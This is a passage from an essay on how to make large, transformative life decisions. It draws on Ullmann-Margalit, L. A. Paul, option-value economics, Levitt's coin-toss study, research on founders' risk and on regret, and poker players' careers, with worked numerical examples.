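Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay of 1984–85 that she later reworked as *Big Decisions*, compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. At the small end she put choices like taking one sweet from a bowl of identical ones, where a person has no reason to prefer any of them and simply picks. At the large end she put decisions with four marks:

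- The choice is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and desires abruptly.
- She cannot go back, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows both of these things when she chooses.
- The option she turns down keeps a "shadow presence" in her life, and she may measure her success against it.

Her examples include King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry, defectors from the Eastern bloc, and a gifted young person who must choose between the piano and mathematics. Shahar Hechtlinger, a researcher interviewed in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, also counts decisions that only some people face, such as whether to report a sexual assault.

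On the usual account, a rational person picks whatever best satisfies her desires, given her beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit called these beliefs and desires a person's "rationality base". A big decision replaces this base with a new one that the person cannot work out in advance. *Big Decisions* mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. The result was bad by his old standards but good by his new ones. Ullmann-Margalit did not think this made people who face such choices irrational, because there may be no optimal way for them to choose.

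### Whether anyone can value a life she has not lived

The philosopher L. A. Paul made the problem widely known with her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), an article, gives the simplest version of her argument about parenthood. Paul thinks nobody can know beforehand what having a child will be like for them, though couples are supposed to decide by imagining it. She borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary still learns something when she first sees red, and until then she cannot tell whether she will find it joyful or terrifying. Paul thinks a childless person likewise cannot put even an approximate value on being a parent, and without a value for each outcome, nobody can compare expected values.

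Rules for choosing without known odds do not help. The maximin rule, for example, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires knowing how bad each outcome would be. Paul concludes that people cannot rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, on the basis of what they think parenthood would be like. They may have other reasons, as farmers did when they needed more workers. Paul accepts that a person who grieves over infertility because she believes parenthood would have been the best life for her is not responding rationally, though Paul does not think she is to blame.

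Several philosophers reply that people know more than this beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Sharadin (2015) thinks reasonable expectations are enough and that a person can base them on parts of parenthood she already knows, such as being short of sleep and money. Paul answers that anyone who knows enough in this way has already had the transformative experience. This reply protects her principle but makes it apply to fewer people, since many adults have looked after somebody. Her argument is strongest for changes with no near equivalent, such as gaining hearing or sight for the first time.

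A more direct answer to Paul's argument is to rely on other people's testimony. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) defends several ways of estimating the value of an unfamiliar experience. It describes a mystery box that everyone is glad to have looked into, although nobody can describe the experience. A person can rationally decide to look. If so, she can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like, and a premise of Paul's argument fails. Paul replies that someone who relies on testimony is no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for her, and that an authentic choice has to rest on values she assigns herself. This objection is weaker than the original, because a choice can be rational without being authentic in Paul's sense.

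Real choices of this kind do not please everyone, however. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives the example of a survey in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who does not know which group she will be in does not know her odds. Paul raised a similar difficulty about having children. The studies she cites suggested that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with life than people without children, though the results were mixed. Someone who went by the average would stay childless however much she longed for a child, which Paul found bizarre. But if people who want children tend to be happier as parents than people who do not, her longing is also evidence about how happy she would be as a parent. Paul thought the research could not yet support such personal predictions. A couple can still give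 weak evidence a little weight.

Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. The couple should ask whether they want to find out what parenthood is like and who they will become, whatever the answer is. Duke and Hall also count learning as part of the payoff of a small bet. Learning is a good reason to try a strange restaurant but a worse reason to have a child, who will have to live with the result. *Choosing to be changed* objects that a person who chooses only for discovery ignores her moral reasons and her existing sense of who she is. The wish for discovery is also no help in choosing between two unknown lives, since the gifted young person would learn something new as either a pianist or a mathematician.

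These replies don't settle whose values the man who feared becoming boring should use. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of a person's past, present and future values. Suppose the man rates fatherhood at −20 by his present values, with his present life at 0, but expects to rate it at +50 once he is a father. With equal weights for present and future, fatherhood scores +15. It falls below zero only if his present values get more than 71 per cent of the weight. Paul objects that averaging treats a future self like a stranger, and that it is hard to tell whether the two selves measure on the same scale.

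Giving later values too much weight is also dangerous, since a drug addict may come to want the drug above everything else. Ullmann-Margalit's story suggests a possible test, which is whether people approve of their new preferences. The boring father did, whereas Hall, by her own account in Bet On It, felt like a prisoner in her own life. The test is imperfect, because people can also come to approve of a narrow or servile life.

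Paul's argument matters less in practice than it first appears to. The BMJ's *Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (2025), which discusses abortion, notes that if unforeseeable change undermined a person's ability to choose, it would also do so for chemotherapy, migration and giving birth. Doctors have to disclose the material risks and the alternatives, but the law does not expect patients to predict how their values will change. A person who weighs those risks and alternatives has chosen carefully, even if she has not maximised anything.

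### What waiting is worth

Sometimes a person can put off the decision. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if a decision is irreversible and more information is on its way, the chance to wait for that information has a value of its own. Their example was building on unspoilt land. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher proved that the two models are equivalent in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

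Suppose that moving abroad for good is equally likely to be worth +100 or −60 to the nurse. Moving now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = +20, so she would go under the poker player's rule. Now suppose she could first work there for three months, which would lower her total by 5 but tell her which outcome to expect. She would then move only if the move was worth +100, so the trial is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 45, which is 25 more than moving at once. A poker player seldom has this option, because he cannot pay to see his opponent's cards before deciding whether to bet.

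| What the nurse does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 |
| Moves at once | 20 |
| Tries it first, with a trial that is always right | 45 |
| Tries it first, with a trial that is right 80% of the time | 29 |
| Tries it first, with a trial that is right 65% of the time | 17 |
| Moves at once, but can return and limit the loss to 15 | 42.5 |

The value of waiting does not depend on risk aversion, as Fisher notes, and the nurse in this example has none because she counts every unit equally. Pindyck explains that a firm that invests now gives up the option to wait for new information, and that this loss is a cost of investing, just like the price of a machine. The last row shows that a good way back is nearly as valuable as a trial, so waiting matters most when going back is difficult. *Divorce and the option value of marital search* (Filoso, 2008) applies this idea to marriage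 and tests whether legalising divorce made marriage a less irreversible investment.

According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, waiting helps only if the person can learn something by it. Fisher and Hanemann add in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that an irreversible action may still be the right one, since irreversibility is only a drawback to weigh against the benefits. They also distinguish information that arrives anyway from information that only acting can produce. An oil company has to drill to find out what lies under the seabed, which strengthens the case for drilling a little.

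If Paul is right, parenthood is like the oil field, because waiting will not show a couple what it is like to have a child. But they cannot try it on a small scale first, as a driller can with an exploratory well. They can learn other things by waiting, such as whether they still get on after a hard year, and these may matter more to the decision than the feeling Paul describes.

Delay can also be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids wasted spending but allows more warming. A woman who waits five years to be sure about having a child may find that she no longer can. In the nurse's case, the perfect trial remains the better choice until the delay cuts the possible gain from 100 to 50. But the offer of a job abroad may disappear, and then she has to compare 20 with nothing.

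### Experiments and bets

The economist and columnist Tim Harford discusses Duke's advice in *Why living experimentally beats taking big bets*. He agrees that people should embrace uncertainty, but he prefers experiments to large bets. Most of the benefit of a bet comes from its result, while an experiment is useful mainly because it improves the next choice, even if it loses money.

Suppose the nurse is considering three cities, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of suiting her. If she picks one and moves, she has a 33 per cent chance of a good result. If she first spends a month in each, and a month is long enough to tell, she has a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one that suits her. Short trials before she commits raise her chance of a good result without changing the odds for any city.

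Duke would probably agree, since she recommends trying things when little is at stake. But her phrase "thinking in bets" is misleading for choices like these, because it directs attention to whether the odds are good enough to go ahead now. Thinking in experiments also means asking whether one could learn more first.

In Smart Bear's *Deciding whether an investment is worthwhile* (2024), the software entrepreneur Jason Cohen similarly separates bets and trials from "investments", which take years, promise a large return and leave room for only one or two at a time. Choosing a career or founding a company fits this definition. Suppose one project costs $50,000, takes a year and is certain to pay $1 million, while another requires the same money and time but has a 10 per cent chance of paying $10 million. Both have the same expected value, but Cohen thinks few people without millions in the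 bank would choose the second. He considers expected value the right tool for a portfolio, such as 20 start-ups or 1,000 poker hands, as long as the results are not correlated.

Bernoulli's curve already accounts for that preference. By his formula, someone who owns $100,000 would value the risky project at about $85,000, less than she already has, so she should refuse it even if the safe one did not exist. Cohen's better point is that people rarely know the odds or the payoff of a career, so he advises them to estimate the payoff to the nearest power of ten and go ahead only if success would be enormous. This leaves a margin for error, but they still need to estimate the odds, because both of his projects pass the test.

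### Making a large choice smaller

McCoy and Ullman write in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* that people tend to delay a transformative decision, drift into it or break it into manageable chunks. Ullmann-Margalit thought breaking it up was the reasonable course where possible. A woman unsure about marrying a man can live with him first. A professor offered a post in a country she has never visited can ask to teach there for a term, then spend a year there with her family, and only then decide. Each step is small and reversible, so by the end the choice may no longer feel like a leap.

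A reader of Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021) described a case that suits this method. He was 58, had worked in manufacturing for most of his adult life and had a wife to support, and he asked how to tell whether it was foolish to want to become a financial planner. If his training allows it, he could keep his job while he studies in the evenings and looks after a few clients at weekends. His employer might also give him six months' unpaid leave. He would lose some sleep and pay, but he would learn whether he likes the work and whether clients come, which nobody can tell him now. Unlike tournament players, who reduce a bet by selling shares in it, he can reduce his without a buyer.

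A trial can mislead because the person knows she can leave. A couple who live together for a year may put up with things they could not bear for forty, and a visiting professor does not have to make lasting friends. The nurse's trial has to be right at least 69 per cent of the time to be better than moving at once. Below 62.5 per cent it is useless, because she should move even if it goes badly. She can make it more accurate by making it less like a holiday, for instance by going in winter, renting an ordinary flat and working normal shifts.

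A person can also make a series of small decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one. Ullmann-Margalit called this drifting. She quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who wrote that people can end up locked into a career or marriage without ever having decided on it, and who cite a study that found criminal careers beginning in the same way. Staged commitment can look like drifting because it also consists of small steps, but the person decides in advance when she will stop and what would make her turn back. The man of 58 might decide to return to his old plans if he does not have a certain number of clients after a year.

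### Ruin outside money

Drug addiction, Ullmann-Margalit's other example of drifting, is a kind of ruin that can't be measured in money. A gambler who has lost half his money can halve his stake, but someone who risks her health, her freedom or her life usually cannot reduce the risk to match what she has left, so making many small bets works against her. If she takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of death every week for twenty years, the chance that it kills her at some point is 65 per cent. The same risk of losing $100 would cost her 10 cents a week on average, which almost any weekly benefit would cover, but when the risk is death, each week's benefit has to be worth at least a thousandth of everything she still hopes to do.

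Similarly, Bankman-Fried's 25-year prison sentence will take up much of his remaining life, and nobody can serve a tenth of it for him the way an investor can take a tenth of a poker player's loss. An illegal shortcut is therefore not a small bet just because it costs no money to try.

Lost years are harder to classify. People get a new day as reliably as Kelly's gambler gets his weekly dollar, so a wasted afternoon matters little. But some things can be done only in certain years. If a woman who wants children spends the years from 33 to 38 on a company that fails, the years from 63 to 68 cannot replace them. People also have time for only a few long commitments. A forty-year working life has room for eight commitments of five years, and if each has an independent 10 per cent chance of great success, there is a 43 per cent chance that none achieves it.

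Few of these losses rule out all later choices. Hall built a new career after her addiction, and people start again after prison. A person should give such outcomes their full weight, as a poker player should with ruin, and then ask whether a trial, a limit set in advance or a different plan would remove the risk. Often one of these would, and the person would give up much less than they would lose otherwise.

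### Marriage as a barrier to exit

Hall's marriage is a case against the idea, found in the arguments about waiting, that being able to reverse a choice is always valuable. When she and Sasha Chapin met, they lived in different countries, had both recently gone through break-ups and had, she writes, "severely incompatible communication styles". For their first date he moved in with her for a week. They were engaged within a couple of months and married within a year. In the passage that Bet On It quotes, she recalls several moments when she is fairly sure they would have separated without the "barrier to exit" of marriage. She now describes herself and Chapin as one of those annoying couples who glow with affection.

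Being able to leave easily can make a marriage worse, although economists who put a value on waiting usually assume that a spare option does no harm, because its owner uses it only when it makes her better off. A wife may leave during a crisis that she would have been glad to get through. Her husband, knowing that she can leave easily, may hesitate to change countries, give up a job or have a child with her, which makes the marriage worth less to both of them. Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that some choices transform a person through the act of choosing, not through what happens later. On her view, when the reasons for two options don't settle the choice, a person can give herself a new reason by committing to one. Someone who keeps every alternative open may never get the benefit of having committed.

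Marriage's barrier to leaving is most useful after a trial. Suppose half of all couples are well matched and would gain 100 by staying together, while the other half would lose 60, and couples who part end up with 0. Each couple goes through three crises. If they are free to leave, a badly matched couple parts at the first crisis, and a well-matched couple parts at each crisis with probability 0.3. If they are married, any couple parts at each crisis with probability 0.1. Staying free is then worth 0.5 × 0.7³ × 100, or about 17, on average. Marrying at once is worth about 15, because the barrier also keeps badly matched couples together. Couples who first give up 5 for a trial that reveals how well matched they are, and marry only if they are well matched, can expect about 31.

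These odds are invented, and a couple's real odds could favour either staying free or marrying at once. Hall's experience is a single case. She cannot know that the relationship would have ended without the marriage, and people kept in a miserable or violent marriage by the same barrier would describe it differently. She also counts leaving a partner among the risks worth taking, so she does not think every relationship needs a barrier. Where divorce is available, marriage is a fairly mild barrier, since a spouse who still wants to leave after several months can do so. Much of the benefit may come from that delay, which stops a person from leaving on a bad night.

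## What happened to people who took the large bet

Researchers cannot know how Cate Hall's life, or anyone else's, would have gone without one large choice, but they can compare people who took a large risk with people who did not. A simple comparison is unreliable because the two groups may have differed from the start. People who quit their jobs, for example, may have had worse jobs or more savings than those who stayed, so if they are happier a year later, quitting may not be the reason.

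### A coin toss for people who could not decide

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) avoided this problem by using a coin toss. In January 2013, the economist Steven Levitt opened a website for people who were struggling with a decision. Visitors picked a question from a menu, rated their happiness, estimated how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant not making it for at least that long. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. About 30 per cent also named a friend or relative whom he could ask.

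People made 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Roughly 8,000 of these concerned ten questions that Levitt classed as important, based on ratings by people outside the experiment. The most common were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses) and whether to break up with a partner (1,686). The other tosses included decisions about diets, tattoos and facial hair.

Many people followed the coin toss, at least some of the time. On important questions, those who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to report a change than those who got tails. On less important questions, the gap was 36 percentage points after two months.

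Because the coin is random, people who got heads had, on average, jobs as bad and partners as difficult as people who got tails. Any later gap in average happiness must therefore come from the coin or from chance differences between the groups. For important questions, Levitt's results imply a gap of about 0.24 points on a ten-point scale after six months. If the coin affected happiness only by changing decisions, the whole gap comes from the 11.2% of people whose decisions it changed. They must have gained an average of 0.24/0.112, or about 2.15 points.

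That effect is large, about twice the one-point gap between everyone who made an important change and everyone who did not. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.4 points. After two months, the estimated effect on happiness was too small to tell from zero, but people who had changed because of the coin were already more likely to think they had decided correctly.

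Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about important changes. Someone who is undecided expects to be about equally well off either way. If undecided people judged their options correctly, those who made a change because of the coin toss would do no better on average than those who decided against one because of it.

### How much weight the coin can bear

The results for single decisions are much less certain than the combined result. The table gives Levitt's estimates after six months, with the range in which the true effect probably lies.

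| Decision | People who answered | Rise in the chance of a change after heads | Estimated gain in happiness | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit a job | 908 | 7 points | 5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Break up | 573 | 16 points | 2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Go back to school | 464 | 13 points | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Have a child | 181 | 19 points | −0.5 | −3.0 to 2.1 |
| Start a business | 196 | 8 points | 5.3 | −5.9 to 16.4 |

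The coin changed the decisions of only about 60 of the 908 people who asked about their jobs (7 per cent), and few people can gain 5.2 points on a ten-point scale. The estimate for starting a business could mean anything from a disastrous loss to a gain larger than the scale allows. Six months is also too short to judge the effects of starting a company or having a child.

The method assumes that the coin affected happiness only through people's decisions. But someone who dislikes his job may feel gloomier when the flip comes up for staying, and someone who gets heads may feel hopeful without doing anything. Levitt divides the gap in happiness by 0.112, which also multiplies any such side effect by about nine. If heads raised people's happiness by a tenth of a point for some other reason, the estimate would be about 0.9 points too high.

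Many people also dropped out. The six-month analysis of important questions covers 2,874 people, about 36 per cent of those who tossed a coin on such a question, partly because the experiment ended before some surveys were due. Among people whose friends or relatives said they had followed the coin, 75 per cent answered the six-month survey, compared with 68 per cent of those said not to have followed it. Levitt estimates that this difference could account for 25 to 30 per cent of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months. More reassuringly, he found no sign that happy people were more likely to reply if they had got heads than if they had got tails.

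Friends and relatives rated the happiness of people who had made a change about as highly as those people did themselves, so there is little evidence that people exaggerated their happiness to justify the change. But too few friends and relatives replied for Levitt to check the coin's estimated effect in the same way.

The volunteers were mostly young, educated men who liked Levitt's earlier work and were willing to let a coin toss influence their life choices. Levitt considered whether they were unusually slow to make obvious changes, in which case his results would overstate the benefit for other people. He doubted it, because people who had put off an obvious change should have been happier within two months. That argument is weak for break-ups, which often hurt at first even when they are a good idea.

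Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to people who are undecided. The results are some evidence in favour of quitting for someone who has spent a year debating whether to leave a job, but they give no reason to quit to someone who likes theirs, because the study didn't include such people.

These results are weaker evidence about the risk of ruin that worries bankroll specialists, because an average gain of two points could include a few people who lost everything. In the 2016 version of the paper, Levitt split the sample by income. Six months after an important change, people with incomes above $50,000 had gained an estimated 3.1 points, and people with lower incomes only 0.6. This fits the specialists' view, since people with more money can usually absorb a bad result more easily, but a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in fifteen, so it proves little.

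On Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen asked Silver about the study, and Silver said he tosses coins to choose between Italian food and sushi. A holiday destination was about the largest thing he would leave to chance, and he tries to be analytical about important career decisions. He admitted he must have some bias towards the status quo, but he thought his restlessness offset it. Levitt's result gives a restless person less reason to change than it gives someone who always stays put.

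### What founders with venture capital received

Starting a company is the standard example of a large bet with a large upside. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) studied founders backed by venture capital over about twenty years. These founders accept a salary below the market rate in return for a share of the company's value when it goes public or another firm buys it. The average founder received $5.8 million from that share, but nearly three quarters received nothing and a few received more than a billion dollars.

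The two economists calculated what this gamble was worth, compared with a safe salaried job, to someone who could take it only once. They expressed this as a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person would value as much as the gamble. Their model follows a founder year by year as she earns, spends and saves without knowing how the company will turn out. A simplified version with a single step shows why the spread of outcomes matters so much.

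Suppose a founder has $1 million, including her savings and the pay she can expect from an ordinary job. Starting the company will cost her $200,000 of that pay. She has a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing for her shares, a 20 per cent chance of $4.4 million, a 4.9 per cent chance of $80 million and a 0.1 per cent chance of $1 billion. These odds are invented to match the average of $5.8 million. After subtracting the lost pay, her expected gain over the ordinary job is $5.6 million.

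Hall and Woodward used the same family of utility curves as Whelan and set risk aversion at 2, which means utility of −1 divided by wealth. With wealth in millions, the job gives the founder a utility of −1. The company gives her an average of

−(0.75/0.8 + 0.2/5.2 + 0.049/80.8 + 0.001/1,000.8) = −0.977.

She would get the same utility from a certain $1.024 million. The company is therefore worth about $24,000 more to her than the job, although its expected value is $5.6 million higher. Hall and Woodward likewise found a value only slightly above zero for a founder with this risk aversion.

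On this curve, even infinite wealth has a utility of 0, so no prize can add more than 1 to the founder's utility. A 25 per cent chance of a prize can therefore raise her expected utility by at most 0.25, and doubling the billion would barely change the gain. Failure would take her utility from −1 to −1.25, so a 75 per cent chance of it lowers her expected utility by 0.19.

The result is sensitive to the curve and to how much the founder has.

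| Person considering the company | Sure gain worth the same as the company |
|---|---|
| Someone who counts every dollar equally | $5.6 million |
| Founder with $10 million, risk aversion of 2 | about $970,000 |
| Founder with $1 million, risk aversion of 1 (Bernoulli's curve) | about $470,000 |
| Founder with $1 million, risk aversion of 2 | about $24,000 |

With a risk aversion of 1, which is closer to what people's behaviour suggests, the founder in the example should clearly start the company. Hall and Woodward's study is therefore stronger evidence about how uneven the payoffs are than about whether a particular person should take the bet. The payoffs are also averages over founders who raised venture capital, so someone with only an idea has to allow for the chance that no fund will back it.

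Investors who hold many such stakes can nearly ignore the spread of outcomes. Someone who owned a hundredth of each of a hundred such founders' stakes would have the same expected payoff of $5.8 million and a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of those stakes would be worth $80 million or more. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that most venture capital investments return less than the fund put in. The funds make their money on rare companies like Google or Airbnb.

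### Going back to a salary

Hall and Woodward's founder cannot recover the pay she gives up, but she can limit the loss by stopping sooner if the company is failing. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argued that earlier researchers had not counted the value of being able to try an idea and drop it when they concluded that entrepreneurs earn less than similar employees and bear more risk.

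Many of those comparisons measured incomes at a single point in time. Suppose a woman who could earn $50,000 a year spends one year on a business that brings her $30,000, then goes back to a $50,000 salary. A comparison made that year shows her earning 40 per cent less than an employee, but over twenty years she loses only 2 per cent of her earnings. Someone whose business does well stays in it and earns more for the remaining nineteen years, so her gain is larger than the first woman's loss.

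To learn what happened to people who took the large bet, a researcher has to follow the same people over time. Manso used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a group of Americans since 1979, when they were teenagers or in their early twenties. He found that many people whose ventures failed soon returned to paid work, with little loss of later pay. When he took this into account, entrepreneurship looked more attractive than it had in earlier studies.

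Suppose the $1 million founder in the example could tell early when her company was failing, and so always quit a failing company after losing $50,000 of pay instead of $200,000. Her certainty equivalent would rise from about $24,000 to about $207,000, at the same odds of success. The gain is so large because three in four founders fail, and quitting early reduces their loss.

This answers only part of Hall and Woodward's case. Most self-employed people never raise venture capital, and someone who tries a year as an electrician can stop at any time. A founder who has taken $5 million from a fund and hired thirty people cannot easily leave after a few months, and she may spend years on a company that is neither failing nor succeeding. But her pay may not stay low for long. Economists who repeated Hall and Woodward's calculation with salaries that rise as the company passes its early milestones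 found that the venture was worth taking for nearly all reasonably risk-averse founders.

Manso's data also cover one generation in one country. An American who left a job in the 1990s could probably find another. Returning to a job would be harder where employers regard a failed business as a disgrace, or where lenders can pursue a founder for the company's debts. Earnings records leave out how a failure affects a marriage or the relatives who lent money. Losses from the trial stay small only if the person stops when it goes badly, and the people most committed to an idea may find stopping hardest.

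### Sharing the risk with other founders

A founder can own parts of ten companies, even though she cannot put a tenth of her time into each. Suppose ten founders each put some of their shares into a pool and receive a tenth of what it earns. Nobody's expected payoff changes. If the ten companies are independent and have the odds in the example, the chance that all ten pay nothing is 0.75^10, or 5.6 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for one company.

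| What each founder with $1 million does | Expected gain over the job | Sure gain worth the same (risk aversion of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all her own shares | $5.6 million | about $24,000 |
| Puts a tenth of her shares into the pool | $5.6 million | about $370,000 |
| Puts all her shares into the pool | $5.6 million | about $1.3 million |

Pooling the first tenth does a great deal of good because it brings in money when her own company has failed and she needs it most. If she succeeds, it costs her only a small part of a fortune. Firms that run such pools, often called exchange funds, have existed for years, but most founders still hold nearly all their wealth in one company.

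One reason may be that founders know more about their own companies than about the others in the pool. A founder who has just lost a large customer has more reason to swap shares than one who has just signed one, so the pool may fill up with weak companies. Founders could reduce this problem by agreeing to pool before any of them knows much, for example when ten of them join the same training programme. Investors may also object, because they want the founder to depend on the company they have paid for. A founder who pooled all her shares might not try as hard, like a poker player who has sold most of his entry, but one who pooled a tenth would keep most of her incentive to work.

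A tax system can also share risk. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) examines proposals to tax founders on the rising value of their shares before they sell. Successful founders would have to give up more of their companies to pay the tax. If the government refunded the tax in full when the shares fell, it would in effect insure unsuccessful founders against part of the downside. Without a full refund, they could pay tax on wealth that later disappeared.

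### What people regret

In the 1990s, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found support for a common argument for bold choices, that people regret the things they did not do, but only in the long run. In the short run, actions hurt more. In one study, about three quarters of the adults they telephoned said that, looking back over their lives, they regretted what they had failed to do more than what they had done. They also described two unhappy students, one who had changed universities and one who had considered it and stayed. Most people expected the one who moved to feel more regret at first and the one who stayed to feel more in the long run.

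Gilovich and others later found that people in China, Japan and Russia also tended to regret what they had not done. When Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies online with 988 Americans, they found a weaker form of the same pattern in three and did not find it in the fourth.

Even a strong pattern of regret over refused bets would not prove that those bets were good ones. Suppose a hundred people each refuse a bet with a ten per cent chance of winning. About ninety of them would have lost, but they never see that loss, and years later they can all picture the win. Someone who took the bet and lost knows how it went, and may since have repaired some of the damage or found something to be glad about. People may therefore regret refusals more, even when refusing was the better choice for most of them.

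Regret still matters to the person who feels it. Someone who expects to wonder for thirty years about the job abroad should count that regret against staying, and count the regret she would feel soon after a bad move against going. Levitt suggested that people may follow a coin toss partly to avoid both kinds of regret, since it is hard to blame oneself for a decision left to chance.

The surveys also ask people to sort their regrets into things they did and things they didn't do, but large choices often fit both groups. A man who spent his twenties in a failed band may describe his regret over the same decision as joining the band or as not finishing his degree.

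### The people who give the advice

Success stories like those of Duke, Hall and Thorp are weak evidence. Suppose many people each make one large bet with a 10 per cent chance of success, and winners are 50 times as likely as losers to write or speak about it afterwards. Winners would then make up about 85 per cent of the people who do so. If the chance of success were 5 per cent, they would make up about 72 per cent. If a win returns 15 times the stake and a loss returns nothing, the first bet gains half the stake on average and the second loses a quarter of it, but an audience would hear nearly the same stories about both.

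Cowen asked Silver in how many of a thousand simulated worlds he would end up roughly where he is, and Silver said 20 per cent, or perhaps less. He had earned his living at online poker until the American government shut down payments to the poker sites. That got him interested in the politicians responsible, and he started his election-forecasting site on what he called "a lark". Someone who made the same decisions in another year would probably not have become famous for them.

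Successful risk-takers also differ from other people before they take the risk. Cate Hall said on Complex Systems' *Stacking the odds* that poker attracts people with a lot of agency but does not, in her view, create it, while the law attracts people with little. If so, it is hard to tell from former players' later careers whether the poker player's rule helped them or they would have done well anyway. Someone with less agency who adopts the rule might not get the same results.

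The odds may also have changed. Hall said the poker boom of the mid-2000s brought in a lot of money when few players had studied the game systematically, so the first ambitious players had a large advantage. Later players had to be good at everything. She sees the same pattern in start-ups. Even honest advice from people who joined early may describe odds that are no longer available.

### Choosing poker itself

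A professional poker player makes a very large number of small bets, but he chooses the career only once or twice. In November 2026 the professional player Matt Glantz wrote a post about what that choice had done to others. Nuwwarah (2026) quotes it at length in *Op-ed*, a column for the magazine Card Player. Glantz thought he was lucky to have found poker at 27, when he already had a family and years of work on a trading floor. He had often watched boys who found the game early, and were good at it, lose their twenties and thirties to it. "Every year feels like one more year", he wrote, until a player is 35 or 45 with a hotel key card and nothing else.

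His account fits the arithmetic of poker. The tournament professional in Mitchell's model needs about seven and a half years before his expected profit clearly outweighs luck. A player who starts at 20 is 27 or 28 by then. His luck in the cards begins to even out over those years, but he has only one chance to use his twenties to train for something else or meet someone.

Continuing to play can look sensible every year. Suppose a young player has a 10 per cent chance each year of winning enough to be secure, and he thinks that chance is worth a year of his time. Each year that he fails, he faces the same choice and decides the same way. After ten years, 35 per cent of such players will still not have succeeded. By then their alternatives are worse, because employers will ask about the missing decade, and this makes another year of poker look comparatively better. Setting a stopping date in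 advance would help.

Nuwwarah, a professional player, largely agrees with Glantz. He writes that poker has given him a lot but has also taken him to some dark places, and that it can lead to a great deal of regret. The regret Glantz describes came from a bold choice, but in Gilovich and Medvec's terms it is about things not done, since the players never built a life outside the card room. The advice to fear inaction would not have helped an eighteen-year-old choose between poker and university, because choosing either meant not doing the other.

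Glantz's sample is also selective. He meets players who are still in the card rooms at 40, but not those who played for three years, saved some money and became teachers. Manso's results suggest that there may be many such people. Glantz gives no numbers, so he cannot say what share of talented teenagers end up with nothing outside the game, which is what an eighteen-year-old needs to know.

### A study that would tell more

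None of this research followed a broad group of people from when they faced a large choice until its results were known many years later. Levitt used random assignment but had only six months of answers from a minority of his volunteers. Hall and Woodward knew what founders received, but not what they would have earned or how they would have lived otherwise. Manso followed people for decades, but they had chosen for themselves whether to start a business.

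A better study would enrol people who are seriously considering a change and record their savings, dependants and estimate of the odds before they decide. It would then make the change easier for a random half. For example, an employer with more applicants for unpaid leave than it can grant could draw lots and promise that the winners could return to their old jobs within a year. The researchers would use public records of pay, bankruptcy, divorce and death to track people who stopped answering surveys, who may include those who fared worst. They should report how many people ended up badly off as well as the average outcome.

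The help would have to change many decisions. Judging by the precision of Levitt's estimates, if it changed the decisions of 11% of participants, a study would need about 40,000 people for a good chance of detecting a half-point gain in happiness. If it changed the decisions of half of them, about 2,000 people would be enough.

Such a study could cover jobs, moves and small businesses, but it would be unethical to run one on whether to have children. The study would also have to rely on what people say after the change, and a new parent or an emigrant may be judging by values she did not hold when she chose.
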